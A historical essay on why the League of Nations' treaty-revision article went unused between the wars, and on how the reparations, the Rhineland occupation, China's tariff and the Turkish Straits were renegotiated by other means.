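Leaving out interested parties would also have meant deciding which states counted as parties. France, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had all signed the Treaty of Versailles. If every signatory counted, the Assembly would have had to exclude many members, including Britain, Italy and Japan. If only Germany and Poland counted, Poland's friends would have kept their vetoes. On the prospects of a majority, Wright cites the American political scientist Pitman Potter, who thought that the defeated states and China had not applied because they were certain the vote would go against them.

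Germany could realistically have won a committee of inquiry at most. The Assembly could appoint one by majority under Article 5, and the British League of Nations Union later proposed such commissions as the normal procedure under Article 19. A careful report might have helped moderates in both countries or kept the quarrel in the newspapers for a year.

Even if the Assembly had advised Poland to reconsider the treaty, Poland would have had to do no more than that. It would have declined to change the clauses, because no Polish government could have ceded the Corridor and survived. Germany would have won a moral victory, but the frontier would have stayed the same. If the Assembly had refused to give the advice, as was much more likely, Poland could have cited that refusal every time Germany raised the subject afterwards.

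## Why the states that gained in 1919 kept the procedure closed

Poland never had to cast that vote, because Germany never filed the request. Hungary, which had lost a far larger share of its land, did not file one either. The states that had gained in 1919 kept Article 19 out of use mainly by making clear in advance that they would concede nothing under it. When another agreement might have given revision a better procedure, they got that agreement's wording changed.

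### What each of them stood to lose

France worried less about its own frontier than about those of its allies. It had about 40 million people to Germany's 60 million or more, and it made up part of the difference through treaties with Poland in 1921, Czechoslovakia in 1924, Romania in 1926 and Yugoslavia in 1927. If Poland lost the Corridor, France would have a weaker ally to Germany's east.

Poland had the most contested frontier in Europe. Wacław Łypacewicz, a former member of its parliament who ran a peace society, put the Polish case to an international peace congress in Vienna in 1932. He spoke for no government, though a Warsaw institute for foreign relations published the paper. In *La revision des traités du point de vue juridique et politique*, Łypacewicz (1933) read Article 19 as narrowly as Chile had. He also argued that a claimant could not rely on dangerous international conditions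 if it had created the danger by threatening war, because it would then profit from its own wrong. He held that the proper remedy in that case was Article 10.

Łypacewicz also had an explanation for the letter of June 1919 in which the Allies told the Germans that the treaty contained machinery for modifying the settlement. He suggested that Clemenceau could have meant the amendment of the Covenant, the ten-yearly review of arms plans, or the Council's power to change the limits on German forces. This reading is strained, since none of those provisions allowed a frontier to be moved. His further point, that Clemenceau had never promised revision without the consent of the parties, is more convincing.

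Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia formed the Little Entente in 1920 and 1921, chiefly to hold Hungary to the Trianon peace treaty. In February 1933 they gave the alliance a permanent council and a common foreign policy. Their spokesmen maintained that revision meant war.

Britain had no land at stake on the continent, and its governments were more willing to discuss revision. In *Revision of Europe's Treaties a Leading and Baffling Issue*, Harold Callender (1933), a *New York Times* correspondent in London, reported that in the spring of 1933 Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald thought a clear prospect of peaceful revision through diplomacy was safer than none and might calm German nationalism. MacDonald did not want to redraw the map, and he hoped to link revision to an agreement on armaments.

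### The reasons for refusing

The most common argument was that one revision would lead to demands for another. Callender described a sequence in which a new eastern frontier for Germany meant reopening the Treaty of Versailles, a change in Austria's status the Treaty of St Germain, and land for Hungary the Treaty of Trianon. If the limits on armaments were also removed, Turkey could ask for a new regime at the Straits. Łypacewicz added that whoever lost from a frontier change would immediately campaign for another. David Hunter Miller had given Wilson much the same warning in 1919.

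The claims were similar enough that a concession to one state would have encouraged the others, but the claimants were not united. As Callender pointed out, Italy would not have minded German expansion at Poland's expense but did not want Germany to absorb Austria and reach the Brenner Pass. Hungary wanted its own land back but did not want Germany as a neighbour. A confident defender of the settlement could have exploited these differences and satisfied one claimant at a time. The argument that any concession would encourage other claims is also too broad, because it would rule out correcting even an admitted mistake.

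Łypacewicz thought that revision would produce worse frontiers anyway, since nobody agreed on what made a frontier just. He cited an American jurist, Professor Burgess, who thought just and durable borders meant partitioning Switzerland and Belgium and giving the Netherlands and Denmark to Germany. His own figures are more persuasive. Restoring the old Hungarian kingdom would have freed 2.5 million Hungarians from foreign rule and put 8 million Slovaks, Romanians and Yugoslavs under it. Granting the German claims would have made 3.5 million Poles a minority.

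These figures describe the largest claims, however. A frontier in southern Slovakia that followed the language line more closely would have left fewer people living as minorities. Łypacewicz conceded that some changes elsewhere would do the same. He listed several, all of which would have taken land from Britain, Italy or Germany, and none from Poland or its allies.

A further objection was that giving up land also meant giving up military strength. Łypacewicz noted that the peacemakers themselves had given South Tyrol to Italy and part of Teschen to Czechoslovakia partly for strategic reasons. A state that surrendered a defensible border would be weaker in the next negotiation, and could not recover the border if the other side broke its word. Political scientists now call this a commitment problem, and the American scholar Frederick Dunn made a related argument in the 1930s about states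 that must rely on self-help. The danger was real, as Czechoslovakia showed when it gave up its fortified frontier in the autumn of 1938 and ceased to exist less than six months later. But the objection applied only to some treaties, since no state's defences depended on China's customs tariff or on the rules for trains crossing the Corridor.

French governments concluded that security had to come before revision. They would discuss changes once other powers had promised to defend what remained. The principle was reasonable, and Lord Robert Cecil's draft of January 1919 had offered something close to it, since a state that accepted a recommended change would have kept the League's guarantee. But France needed the promise to come from Britain, and Britain would not give it. In the Locarno treaties of 1925 Britain guaranteed Germany's western frontiers but not its eastern ones. Austen Chamberlain,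 the foreign secretary who negotiated them, wrote privately that no British government would ever risk the bones of a British grenadier for the Polish Corridor. Britain was inviting Poland to negotiate over its territory while declining to protect whatever Poland kept. Under those conditions "security first" amounted to a refusal, though France was not solely responsible for it.

After January 1933 the defenders could also say that revision would reward threats. Callender described Europe's dilemma as whether to grant an extreme nationalist government what it had declined to grant socialist and moderate ones. Many people in Britain had favoured treaty revision before Hitler took power, but the persecution of the Jews turned much of that opinion against it within weeks. Chamberlain, by then out of office, told the House of Commons that this was "not a Germany to which we can afford to make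 concessions."

He was right about Hitler's Germany. The argument does less to explain why earlier German governments, which asked politely, got nothing on the eastern frontier. Revision would never happen if other states saw too little danger in moderate governments to need to make concessions, and considered violent governments too dangerous to receive any.

Finally, the smaller states complained that they would have to make the concessions that reconciled the great powers. Łypacewicz thought it naive to imagine Britain handing Gibraltar to Spain or Cyprus to Greece, or Italy returning South Tyrol to Austria. He wrote that an international conference might alter the borders of small states, but only by threatening them. This described British and Italian habits fairly, but it was a weak objection to Article 19, because every small member had a seat in the Assembly and, on the strict reading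 of the voting rule, a veto. The Little Entente had much better reason to fear a private meeting of the great powers, which Mussolini proposed in 1933.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

Nine years earlier, the League had tried to close the gaps in the Covenant that left some wars lawful. The Geneva Protocol of October 1924 prohibited all aggressive war between its signatories and offered compulsory settlement in return. Legal disputes would go to the Permanent Court, subject to each state's reservations. In other disputes, the Council would first try to conciliate the parties. If it failed, either party could require the other to accept arbitration. If neither wanted arbitration, the Council could impose a decision by a unanimous vote, not counting the parties. If the Council could not agree, it had to send the case to arbitrators. A state that defied the result risked economic sanctions,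 or every measure the Covenant provided against an aggressor if it took up arms against the result.

Nikolaos Politis, a Greek jurist, and Edvard Benes, the Czechoslovak foreign minister and chief architect of the Little Entente, wrote the official commentary, *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (1924). It presented the system as covering every international dispute, but then listed exceptions that the Council, the Court or the arbitrators would have to reject at the outset. The last was "disputes which aim at revising treaties and international acts in force", together with any that sought to jeopardise a signatory's territory.

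The Protocol does not contain this exception. Someone had proposed adding it, but the two committees responsible for the text agreed unanimously that the point was too obvious to need an article and that a mention in the commentary would be enough. They also saw no need to defend it. By 1924, delegates at Geneva could therefore treat the exclusion of treaty revision as common sense.

There was a respectable reason to exclude treaty revision from arbitration under the Geneva Protocol. Arbitrators normally decide what the parties' rights are, and few governments would have let a panel take those rights away. But the Protocol was meant to end every dispute without war, so its arbitrators were to decide on grounds of equity where international law supplied no rule. With revision excluded, a state with a grievance against a treaty would have given up its right to fight and received no binding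 procedure in exchange.

The committees saw the difficulty in a related kind of dispute, over matters such as immigration that international law left to each state alone. The Protocol barred arbitrators from ruling on these matters. Politis and Benes thought it unjust to presume that a state was an aggressor if this rule had blocked its claim and it was "in despair driven to war", provided it had first taken the matter to the League under Article 11. A state whose claim failed because it concerned a treaty might have been just as desperate, but the passage on treaty revision makes no such allowance.

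Governments could still have asked the Assembly for advice under Article 19, since the Protocol left the Covenant in place. The Protocol never took effect. Miller (1925) records in *The Geneva Protocol* that 48 members voted for it in the Assembly, without opposition, and that sixteen states had signed by the end of 1924. Only Czechoslovakia had ratified it. Britain's new Conservative government rejected the Protocol in March 1925, chiefly because it did not want more enforcement duties, not because the Protocol excluded treaty revision.

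### Mussolini's Four-Power Pact

In March 1933 MacDonald and Sir John Simon, his foreign secretary, visited Rome, where Mussolini handed them the draft of a pact between Italy, Britain, France and Germany. The four were to follow a common policy in Europe and induce other states to adopt it. Germany would gain equality in armaments by stages. Simon and MacDonald took the draft to Paris, and the French government described it in a note to Washington, which survives with Hull's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*. According to the note, Article 2 laid down the principle that treaties could be revised "as provided for in the Pact of the League of Nations", meaning the Covenant. According to *Seeking World Peace*, a New Zealand press report, a version published in the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* limited revision to cases where a critical situation might otherwise arise.

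Formally, Mussolini was asking the great powers only to affirm Article 19. But if France and Britain had committed themselves in advance to the principle of revision, Poland and the Little Entente would have faced the next German or Hungarian claim without their main protector. They could still have voted no in Geneva, but they would have been isolated.

According to a story the American ambassador in Rome heard, Édouard Daladier, the French premier, was talking to a journalist when he received the draft. He read it and passed it across in disgust, saying, "That's what you get when MacDonald travels around Europe." *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State* (Long, 1933) includes this and other gossip about the negotiations.

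The formal French reply was more careful. Daladier and his foreign minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, said that a board of four powers could not decide matters without the countries concerned. They would consult Belgium, Poland and the Little Entente, and they insisted on tying revision and armaments to security. They also warned that it would be dangerous to use Article 19 without a procedure for applying it. That was true, but the Assembly had declined to work one out when China asked in 1929.

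France's allies protested more loudly. The Little Entente issued public warnings, and Marshal Piłsudski, who controlled the Polish government, surprised his own army by summoning it to Vilna for a review. British, French and German drafts followed during April and May. According to Long, Mussolini agreed to every change anyone suggested because he wanted a pact of some kind. The Germans held out longer. In *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*, Norman Davis, the chief American negotiator on disarmament, reported in May that Germany had proposed serious amendments to the French text and that none of the other three powers would support them. He had heard this from the Italian ambassador in London.

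The text that the four governments initialled on 7 June no longer affirmed any principle of revision. The governments agreed to examine proposals for methods of giving effect to Articles 10, 16 and 19 of the Covenant, and left the decisions to the League's regular organs. Article 19, the only surviving reference to treaty revision, was thus listed with the guarantee of territory (Article 10) and the article on sanctions (Article 16), which both protected the existing borders. This kept the French linkage of revision with security. Britain and France had the largest colonial holdings, and the Italian ambassador in Paris assured Davis that a clause on common action in colonial matters had disappeared after the very first draft.

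British Official Wireless' *The Four-Power Pact* reported a despatch in which Simon explained that the pact was in no sense a substitute for the Covenant. French officials called the final version "innocuous", according to *Four Power Pact Accepted*, another newspaper report. The American magazine TIME called it "emasculated beyond recognition". Even the permanent council of the Little Entente had accepted the French version.

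*Peace of Europe*, a press report on the July signing, credits the Little Entente and Poland with forcing the revision of the draft. More precisely, they applied the pressure and France provided the wording. Opinion in London also helped, because after the debates in Parliament MacDonald could hardly press the French to oblige Hitler.

The pact never came into force. The French parliament did not ratify it, Germany left the League in October, and nobody examined methods for applying Article 19. Even so, France had offended Poland by signing an agreement that dealt with frontiers in Poland's absence. In January 1934 Poland made its own non-aggression agreement with Germany.

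### Why Germany did not apply

Germany could have filed an application in any of its seven years in the League. Elz, in *Foreign policy*, describes German policy between 1919 and 1933 as constantly aimed at revising the treaty, and holds that neither the public nor the politicians could accept any of its basic clauses.

Gustav Stresemann, German foreign minister from 1923 until his death in 1929, set out three priorities in a September 1925 letter to the former crown prince, excerpted on the educational website Alpha History. He wanted a tolerable reparations settlement along with the peace Germany needed to recover, protection for the 10 to 12 million Germans living under foreign rule, and a readjustment of the eastern frontier, which meant recovering Danzig and the Corridor and correcting the border in Upper Silesia. He also wrote that foreign troops had to leave German soil first, and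 that until then German policy must consist of finesse and avoiding great decisions.

An application against Poland would have annoyed France when Stresemann needed French agreement to evacuate the Rhineland and reduce reparations, and it would have forced Britain to take sides in public. Stresemann seems to have expected more from waiting than from an early hearing in Geneva. In April 1926 he wrote to the German embassy in London that Poland would not give up the disputed territory peacefully until economic distress had made the country helpless.

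The Germans did intend to use the League to remove the Corridor. Łypacewicz quotes a book published in 1926 under Stresemann's auspices, which said that the Corridor would be easier to remove with a large army, but that since Germany had none, its path led through the League. Łypacewicz took this as proof that Germany had adopted peaceful revision as a substitute for conquest because it lacked soldiers. The passage also makes it harder to attribute Germany's failure to try Article 19 to indifference.

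Before joining the League, Germany had worked to keep the Council from becoming more hostile. According to the editors' introduction to *Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann Addresses the General Assembly* (1926), Berlin regarded a permanent Polish seat as an obstacle to changing Germany's eastern border. Poland received a temporary seat with the right to stand for re-election. With both Poland and France on the Council, a German government could expect opposition in Geneva to any such change.

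At Locarno, Germany carefully avoided guaranteeing its eastern frontier, but its arbitration treaty with Poland stated that a state's rights could not be changed without its consent, as Łypacewicz was pleased to point out. Poland could already cite that treaty, and a refusal by the Assembly would have given it a second useful document.

Losing a vote in Geneva would also have hurt Stresemann at home. In *Kuno von Westarp's Reichstag Speech against Joining the League of Nations* (1926), Count Westarp, who led the German nationalists in parliament, complained that foreigners read Locarno and Article 10 as a renunciation of German land and people, although the German government did not. He said he did not accept the foreign reading himself, but a defeat would have given it authority, and Westarp's party would have blamed Stresemann for asking for the vote.

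Stresemann's successors had less to lose by offending France after French troops left the Rhineland in 1930. They gave priority to ending reparations and the limits on German armaments, aims that had some British and American sympathy. Hitler had no interest in a procedure that could produce only advice.

### Hungary and the Millerand letter

Hungary, unlike Germany, had a written statement from the Allies about correcting its frontier. In May 1920 the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, sent the Hungarian delegation the final peace terms with a covering letter. He refused to change the borders, but wrote that if the commissions marking them out on the ground found that a line caused local injustice, they could report this to the League's Council, which could then offer to help arrange a correction by agreement. Hungary signed the treaty at Trianon a month later.

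In the letter, Millerand had in mind only small adjustments found necessary on the spot, and any larger one needed the neighbour's consent. Hungarian politicians nevertheless cited it afterwards as a promise of revision. The commissions moved a few villages, but the special route to the Council that the letter had given Hungary closed once the border had been marked out.

The Hungarian government was also in no position to quarrel with its neighbours. In 1924 it obtained an international loan under League supervision to rescue its finances, and in return it undertook to fulfil the Treaty of Trianon loyally. For the next two years a League commissioner controlled part of its revenue. An application under Article 19 in that period would have come close to breaking that undertaking.

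The campaign against Trianon grew louder after 1927, when Hungary signed a treaty of friendship with Italy and the British newspaper owner Lord Rothermere took up its cause. A Revisionist League published maps and pamphlets in several languages. Revisionist writers did not regard the settlement as peace. Lukács begins *Gedanken zur friedlichen Verständigung in Europa* by remarking that "peace" has two contradictory meanings in Europe, and that for the victor it means respect for the peace treaties.

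An application under the 1929 resolution would have required Hungary to specify how much land it wanted, which its propaganda could leave vague. If Hungary had asked only for the districts where Hungarians were a majority, it would have abandoned its claim to the historic kingdom and split its own revisionist movement. If it had asked for the whole kingdom, it would have confirmed everything Łypacewicz wrote about minorities. This dilemma probably deterred Hungary from applying as much as the Little Entente's three certain votes against it.

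### Blocking or non-use

Article 19 failed to change frontiers more because the status quo powers refused revision than because the claimants did not ask for it. Germany and Hungary did not invoke the article largely because they expected to fail, and they had good evidence for this. The Four-Power Pact is the best test, because the Assembly's unanimity rule did not apply to it. The four governments were free to affirm the principle of treaty revision, but France and its allies still got it removed. A looser voting rule in the Covenant would therefore probably not have changed the borders of the Polish Corridor either.

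The absence of requests mattered more on smaller questions. Germany never asked the Assembly for a commission on traffic across the Corridor, nor did Hungary ask for one on a particular stretch of its northern border. Opponents would have found it harder to call either request a threat to peace, and a majority could have granted it under Article 5. Perhaps neither government wanted a small success because it would have made the larger grievance look less urgent.

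Because no state filed a request under Article 19, the defenders of the settlement avoided much embarrassment. France and Poland never had to explain to a full Assembly why a particular clause should stand, and Britain, which favoured revision in general, did not have to vote on a specific case.

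## Treaty revision agreed outside Article 19

The governments that kept Article 19 out of use agreed to many treaty revisions by other means. Between 1923 and 1936 they ended almost all German reparations, withdrew their troops from the Rhineland early, gave China control of its customs duties and let Turkey fortify the Straits. Governments could therefore change these treaties by consent, but most of the agreed changes concerned money, armaments or time limits, and very few moved a frontier.

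### Reparations

The Treaty of Versailles did not state how much Germany owed. The Reparation Commission, a body of creditor governments, set the figure at 132 billion gold marks in April 1921. The Office of the Historian's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, an annotated text of the reparation clauses, shows that the real demand was much smaller. Germany had to start paying on bonds worth 50 billion, and the Commission would issue the other 82 billion only when it thought Germany could afford them. A few days earlier, Germany had offered to take on a capital debt of 50 billion. It accepted the Allied terms in May, under threat of an occupation of the Ruhr.

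The reparation clauses, unlike the frontier clauses, had their own revision procedure. Article 234 required the Reparation Commission to consider Germany's "resources and capacity" from time to time, and allowed it to postpone payments or change their form. The Commission could not cancel any part of the debt without the creditor governments' authorisation. Article 19 also uses the phrase "from time to time", but Article 234 gave a permanent body a duty to act and a question it could investigate.

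Germany fell behind on its reparations deliveries, and in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. The occupation ruined the German currency and then weakened the French one. France needed foreign loans, and in 1924 it accepted a plan from a committee of experts under the American banker Charles Dawes. Annual payments would start at 1 billion gold marks and rise to 2.5 billion. The Dawes Plan did not change the total debt, but it brought Germany a large foreign loan, and the troops left the Ruhr within a year.

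A second committee, under the American industrialist Owen Young, reported in June 1929. According to a U.S. Congress document, Germany would pay an average of 1,988.8 million marks a year for 37 years and varying sums for another 22. This was about a fifth less than the full Dawes payment, and the plan ended foreign supervision of German finances. The governments adopted the plan at The Hague on 20 January 1930, in an agreement under which Germany's previous obligation was "entirely replaced", according to the text published by the Office of the Historian.

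The Hague settlement also helped the smaller defeated states. It ended Austria's remaining obligations and cut Bulgaria's main schedule of payments from about 2.26 billion gold francs to 420 million. It also dealt with a dispute between Hungary and the Little Entente over Hungarian-owned estates that Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had broken up in their land reforms. The owners would claim against a common fund of 219.5 million gold crowns instead of against the three states. Britain, France and Italy agreed to pay into the fund, and Hungary and the three states reserved their positions on what the Treaty of Trianon meant. The Little Entente could evidently reach agreement with Hungary about land when the dispute was over compensation, not sovereignty, and other countries paid part of the compensation.

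The "complete and final settlement" of 1930 lasted about eighteen months. In June 1931 President Hoover proposed that governments suspend all payments to one another for a year. In December a committee of experts reported from Basel on Germany's capacity to pay. A speaker in the House of Commons debate *Lausanne and Geneva Conferences*, recorded in Hansard, quoted the committee's conclusion that promptly adjusting all debts between governments was the only lasting way to restore confidence. The German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, declared on 9 January 1932 that Germany could no longer pay.

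At Lausanne on 9 July 1932, the creditors agreed to replace the Young payments with German bonds worth 3 billion Reichsmarks, less than a fortieth of the 1921 total. A New Zealand newspaper in the Papers Past archive reported the terms as 5 per cent interest and a 1 per cent amortisation charge. The Bank for International Settlements never issued the bonds. The creditors had made ratification depend on relief from their own war debts to the United States, which they did not get, but Germany paid no more reparations anyway. The creditors were giving up very little, because Germany was bankrupt and could not have paid. British and American banks had also lent heavily to German borrowers and did not want reparations to compete with their own claims for scarce foreign currency.

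### The Rhineland

Article 428 of the Treaty of Versailles let Allied troops occupy the Rhineland for fifteen years, until January 1935, and Article 431 promised an earlier withdrawal if Germany met all its obligations. The Office of the Historian's *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)* gives the dates of the withdrawal. The troops left the first zone, around Cologne, in January 1926, after Locarno and a year after the minimum period ended. Belgium, Britain and France agreed at The Hague on 30 August 1929 to begin leaving the rest in September. French troops would leave the last zone once the French and German parliaments had ratified the Young Plan and it was in operation. They left on 30 June 1930, four and a half years early.

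France had good reason to negotiate an early end to the Rhineland occupation. The occupation was due to expire in 1935, so its bargaining value fell every year, and the French government valued a reparations settlement more than a few more years on the Rhine. Britain's new Labour government also wanted its own soldiers home whatever France decided. Poland had no such incentive to negotiate over the Corridor, because its title had no expiry date and waiting did not weaken its legal position.

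### Armaments

Germany pressed its demand for equal rights in armaments at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva. On 23 July 1932 the conference adopted an interim resolution by 41 votes to 2, with Germany and the Soviet Union voting against. The German government then refused to take further part unless the conference recognised equality of rights between states.

Neither Britain nor the United States found the claim convincing. The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, a summary of the American telegrams, records that Secretary of State Henry Stimson studied the documents and concluded that the claim had no legal foundation. Sir John Simon suspected that Germany was more interested in justifying a renunciation of the military clauses. But a disarmament agreement without Germany would have been worth little, and the French government was willing to concede the principle if the others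 tied it to security.

On 11 December the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Germany declared that one guiding principle of the conference should be equality of rights for Germany "in a system which would provide security for all nations". According to the League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year*, the principle also applied to the other states disarmed by treaty, and Germany announced that it would return to the conference. The smaller powers complained that the five had settled the matter in private.

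The declaration promised to end what had been a permanent inequality, but the governments still had to agree on when and how, and it did not increase the troops or weapons Germany could lawfully have. An American proposal, described in Papers Past's *Armaments Problem*, would have given them three years to work out both German equality and French security. Germany could now claim that the others owed it equality, though France could reply that it had conceded this only within a system of security that did not yet exist. A British United Press correspondent reported the next day, in another Papers Past item, that the German delegation was sceptical and might withdraw again if it disliked the methods proposed.

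Britain made a more concrete concession in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to six old battleships, six light cruisers, some small craft and no submarines. The agreement, an exchange of notes in London, allowed Germany to build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany could build submarines up to 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to equality if it gave notice. Germany had openly repudiated the treaty's military limits three months earlier, and the British government thought it better to replace naval limits Hitler was ignoring with a ceiling he had accepted.

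This was revision by consent only in a narrow sense, because Britain made the bargain without the agreement of France and Italy, which had also signed the Treaty of Versailles. In April, Britain had voted in the League Council to condemn Germany for breaking the same part of the treaty.

### China's tariff

The unequal treaties had limited China's import duties to about 5 per cent. The conference that the Assembly had welcomed in 1925 met in Peking that October, and within a month the powers agreed in principle that China should set its own tariff from 1 January 1929. The conference then broke up during the civil war without producing a treaty.

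The Nationalists captured Peking in June 1928 and announced that they would replace the old treaties. The United States recognised China's tariff autonomy in a bilateral treaty the next month. Britain and France followed in December, and Japan in May 1930. Boycotts and strikes had already cost foreign merchants a great deal, and the powers now faced a government that might stop applying the old rates. The powers also retained China's promise of equal treatment, so none had to fear that China would charge its exporters more than a rival's.

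China thus got through separate negotiations some of the treaty revision it had not obtained from the Assembly. But the powers kept their consular courts, which mattered more to the foreigners living in China, and Britain and the United States gave theirs up only in 1943.

### Tacna and Arica

Chile and Peru divided Tacna and Arica in a treaty signed at Lima on 3 June 1929. Peru recovered Tacna. Chile kept Arica, paid Peru 6 million dollars and agreed to provide it with port facilities there. The United States did most of the mediating. President Coolidge, as arbitrator, had ruled in 1925 that the long-delayed plebiscite should go ahead, but American officials in the region decided in 1926 that a fair vote was impossible. Chile and Peru then negotiated directly, with American help.

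The Tacna-Arica settlement of 1929 is the clearest case of a state handing over inhabited territory without a war. But the Treaty of Ancón had left sovereignty over both provinces open, so Chile gave up a claim rather than a recognised title. Chile and Peru also agreed in a protocol that neither would cede any of the land to another state without the other's consent, so Bolivia, the third claimant, could no longer get a port there from Chile alone.

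### Turkey and the Straits

Turkey won the largest territorial revision of the peace treaties by fighting. The Treaty of Sèvres of 1920 gave Greece eastern Thrace and the administration of Smyrna, provided for an independent Armenia, and put Ottoman finances under foreign control. Mustafa Kemal's nationalists rejected it and defeated the Greek army in 1922. Neither Britain nor France wanted another war to save the treaty, which had never come into force, so they negotiated a new one at Lausanne in 1923. Turkey kept Anatolia and eastern Thrace, paid no reparations and abolished the legal privileges of foreigners. Greece and Turkey also agreed to a compulsory exchange of well over a million people.

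Revisionists elsewhere could conclude that force achieved more than compliance. The Allies had negotiated with Turkey as an equal only after it had defeated one of them, while Germany and Hungary, which had signed and ratified their peace treaties, were still being told to prove their good faith.

The Lausanne settlement left Turkey with a grievance because a separate convention demilitarised both shores of the Straits and put an international commission in charge of passage. In April 1936, a month after Germany unilaterally sent troops into the Rhineland, Turkey asked the signatories to revise the convention on the ground that circumstances had changed. A conference at Montreux, which opened in June and finished on 20 July, allowed Turkey to fortify the Straits and take over the commission's functions.

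Turkey's courteous approach helped its case, but so did its strategic position. Italy had just conquered Ethiopia, and Britain and France wanted a friendly government at the Straits. The Soviet Union wanted and got tighter limits on foreign warships in the Black Sea. Italy, which might have objected, stayed away, and the others went ahead without it. It accepted the convention in 1938. The convention also has a better revision clause than Article 19. Any party can propose amendments every five years, and a three-quarters majority can change the tonnage limits on foreign warships if it includes Turkey and three-quarters of the Black Sea states.

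### What made agreement possible

| Change | What the other side conceded | Whose agreement it took | State of the old terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Lausanne, 1923 | Territory and foreign privileges | Greece and the Allies | Overturned by war |
| Reparations, 1924–32 | Money | The creditor governments | In default in 1923, uncollectable by 1932 |
| China's tariff, 1928–30 | A trading privilege | Each treaty power separately | In force, but under threat |
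| Tacna and Arica, 1929 | Half of a disputed territory | Chile and Peru | Plebiscite 35 years overdue |
| Rhineland, 1930 | The last years of an occupation | Belgium, Britain and France | In force |
| Equality of rights, 1932 | A promise about future arms limits | Five powers | In force, with Germany boycotting the conference |
| Naval agreement, 1935 | Limits on the German fleet | Britain | Openly repudiated |
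| Montreux, 1936 | Demilitarised shores | The signatories, without Italy | In force |

Financial terms were the easiest to revise, partly because governments could compromise on a figure and partly because they could refer the question to experts. Bankers could estimate Germany's capacity to pay, and a finance minister who accepted their figure could blame them for it. Nobody had an equivalent way to measure whether a frontier was just. Governments could also, at least in theory, reimpose payments and arms limits if the other side failed to meet its obligations, and Article 430 of the Treaty of Versailles reserved a right to reoccupy the Rhineland if Germany refused to pay reparations.

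In 1926 Belgium was short of money and seriously considered selling Eupen and Malmédy, two small districts it had acquired in 1919, back to Germany. Germany was interested, but France feared the precedent and objected, and the sale fell through. Belgium also wanted compensation for the German marks left in circulation after the occupation. In July 1929 Germany agreed to pay 607.6 million Reichsmarks for them over 37 years, and Belgium kept the districts. France's role in stopping the sale supports the view that the eastern frontiers were protected by more than Polish and Czechoslovak refusals.

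Whether one party could block the others mattered more than how many parties there were. More states signed at Montreux than at Lima, and China also had to deal with many treaty powers. But China negotiated with them one by one, and the states at Montreux went ahead without Italy. A government that needed a unanimous vote in the Assembly could not use either method.

It is less clear whether asking worked better than breaking the rules. Turkey in 1936 and Germany over the Rhineland in 1929 got what they wanted while observing the terms in question. But France compromised on reparations only after a German default and a failed occupation, and Britain agreed to a German fleet after Hitler had repudiated the limits. Even when governments waited for agreement, some pressure usually helped them, such as a Chinese boycott or the Italian navy. A revisionist government would have learned from these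 cases that it needed leverage but did not have to obey the law.

### Whether the concessions came too late

Many writers have argued that the Allies conceded too little to Hitler's predecessors until it was too late to help them, and the dates fit that argument. Stresemann died in October 1929, nine months before the last French troops left the Rhineland. Eleven weeks after they left, the Nazis went from 12 seats in the Reichstag to 107. President Hindenburg dismissed Brüning on 30 May 1932, less than six weeks before the Lausanne conference ended reparations. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, took the credit, and three weeks later the Nazis won 230 seats.

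The equality declaration was no more successful. Papen's government had demanded it, but by 11 December General Kurt von Schleicher was chancellor. The Hawera Star's *Condition by Germany* (1933) reported that Schleicher announced Germany's return to the conference on 27 January 1933 and insisted that Germany would never sign anything that distinguished between the rights of victors and vanquished. He resigned the next day, and Hitler took office on 30 January.

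The opposing view is that earlier concessions would not have saved these governments, because the treaty did not bring them down. The German nationalists' referendum of December 1929 against the Young Plan and the "war-guilt" clause drew only 13.8 per cent of registered voters, according to the Office of the Historian. Unemployment then rose from under two million to about six million, and the Nazi vote rose with it. Domestic politics, not events in Geneva, brought down both Brüning and Schleicher. Brüning had lost Hindenburg's confidence, while Schleicher had no majority and Papen was intriguing against him. On this view concessions might even have done harm, since the troops who left the Rhineland in 1930 were not there to stop Hitler remilitarising it in 1936.

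The sceptics are more convincing on the Rhineland and on equality of rights. German voters turned to the Nazis in enormous numbers just after the French army had left the country, and it is hard to see why they would have voted differently if the troops had left in 1928. An earlier agreement on armaments might have given Schleicher a success to boast about, but it would not have given him a majority.

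Reparations, by contrast, affected the slump itself. Brüning cut wages and public spending during the depression partly to convince the creditors that Germany could not pay, so an earlier settlement would have removed one of his reasons. Delay did more immediate harm in the summer of 1931. Hoover proposed his moratorium on 20 June, and France argued over the conditions until 6 July while money drained out of Germany. A week later the Danat Bank, one of the largest in the country, closed. The German banks had serious troubles of their own, and prompt French agreement might not have saved them, but a faster concession had the best chance of making a difference at this point.

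## How Japan, Italy, Germany and Hungary changed the settlement without consent

In September 1931, officers of the Japanese garrison in southern Manchuria blew up a short stretch of Japan's own railway outside Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to seize the region. The Japanese government had not ordered the attack but accepted the result. Over the next nine years, Italy and Germany also used or threatened force to take territory that no conference had granted them. Hungary recovered land through awards that Germany and Italy dictated.

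### Japan in Manchuria

Japan wanted China to honour its existing treaties. Japan had taken over Russia's lease and railway in southern Manchuria after winning the war of 1904–05, and in 1915 it had pressed China into treaties that extended those rights. China regarded the 1915 treaties as coerced and wanted them revised. Chinese officials obstructed Japanese land leases, built competing railways and tolerated boycotts of Japanese goods. Article 19 offered no way to enforce a treaty, so it was of no use to Japan. Japan could have taken its complaint to the Permanent Court or the Council, but it was China that appealed to the Council, three days after the railway explosion near Mukden in September 1931.

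At Japan's suggestion, the League sent a commission of enquiry led by the Earl of Lytton, a former governor of Bengal. Before the League published the commission's report in October 1932, the Japanese army had set up a nominally independent state, Manchukuo, and Japan had recognised it.

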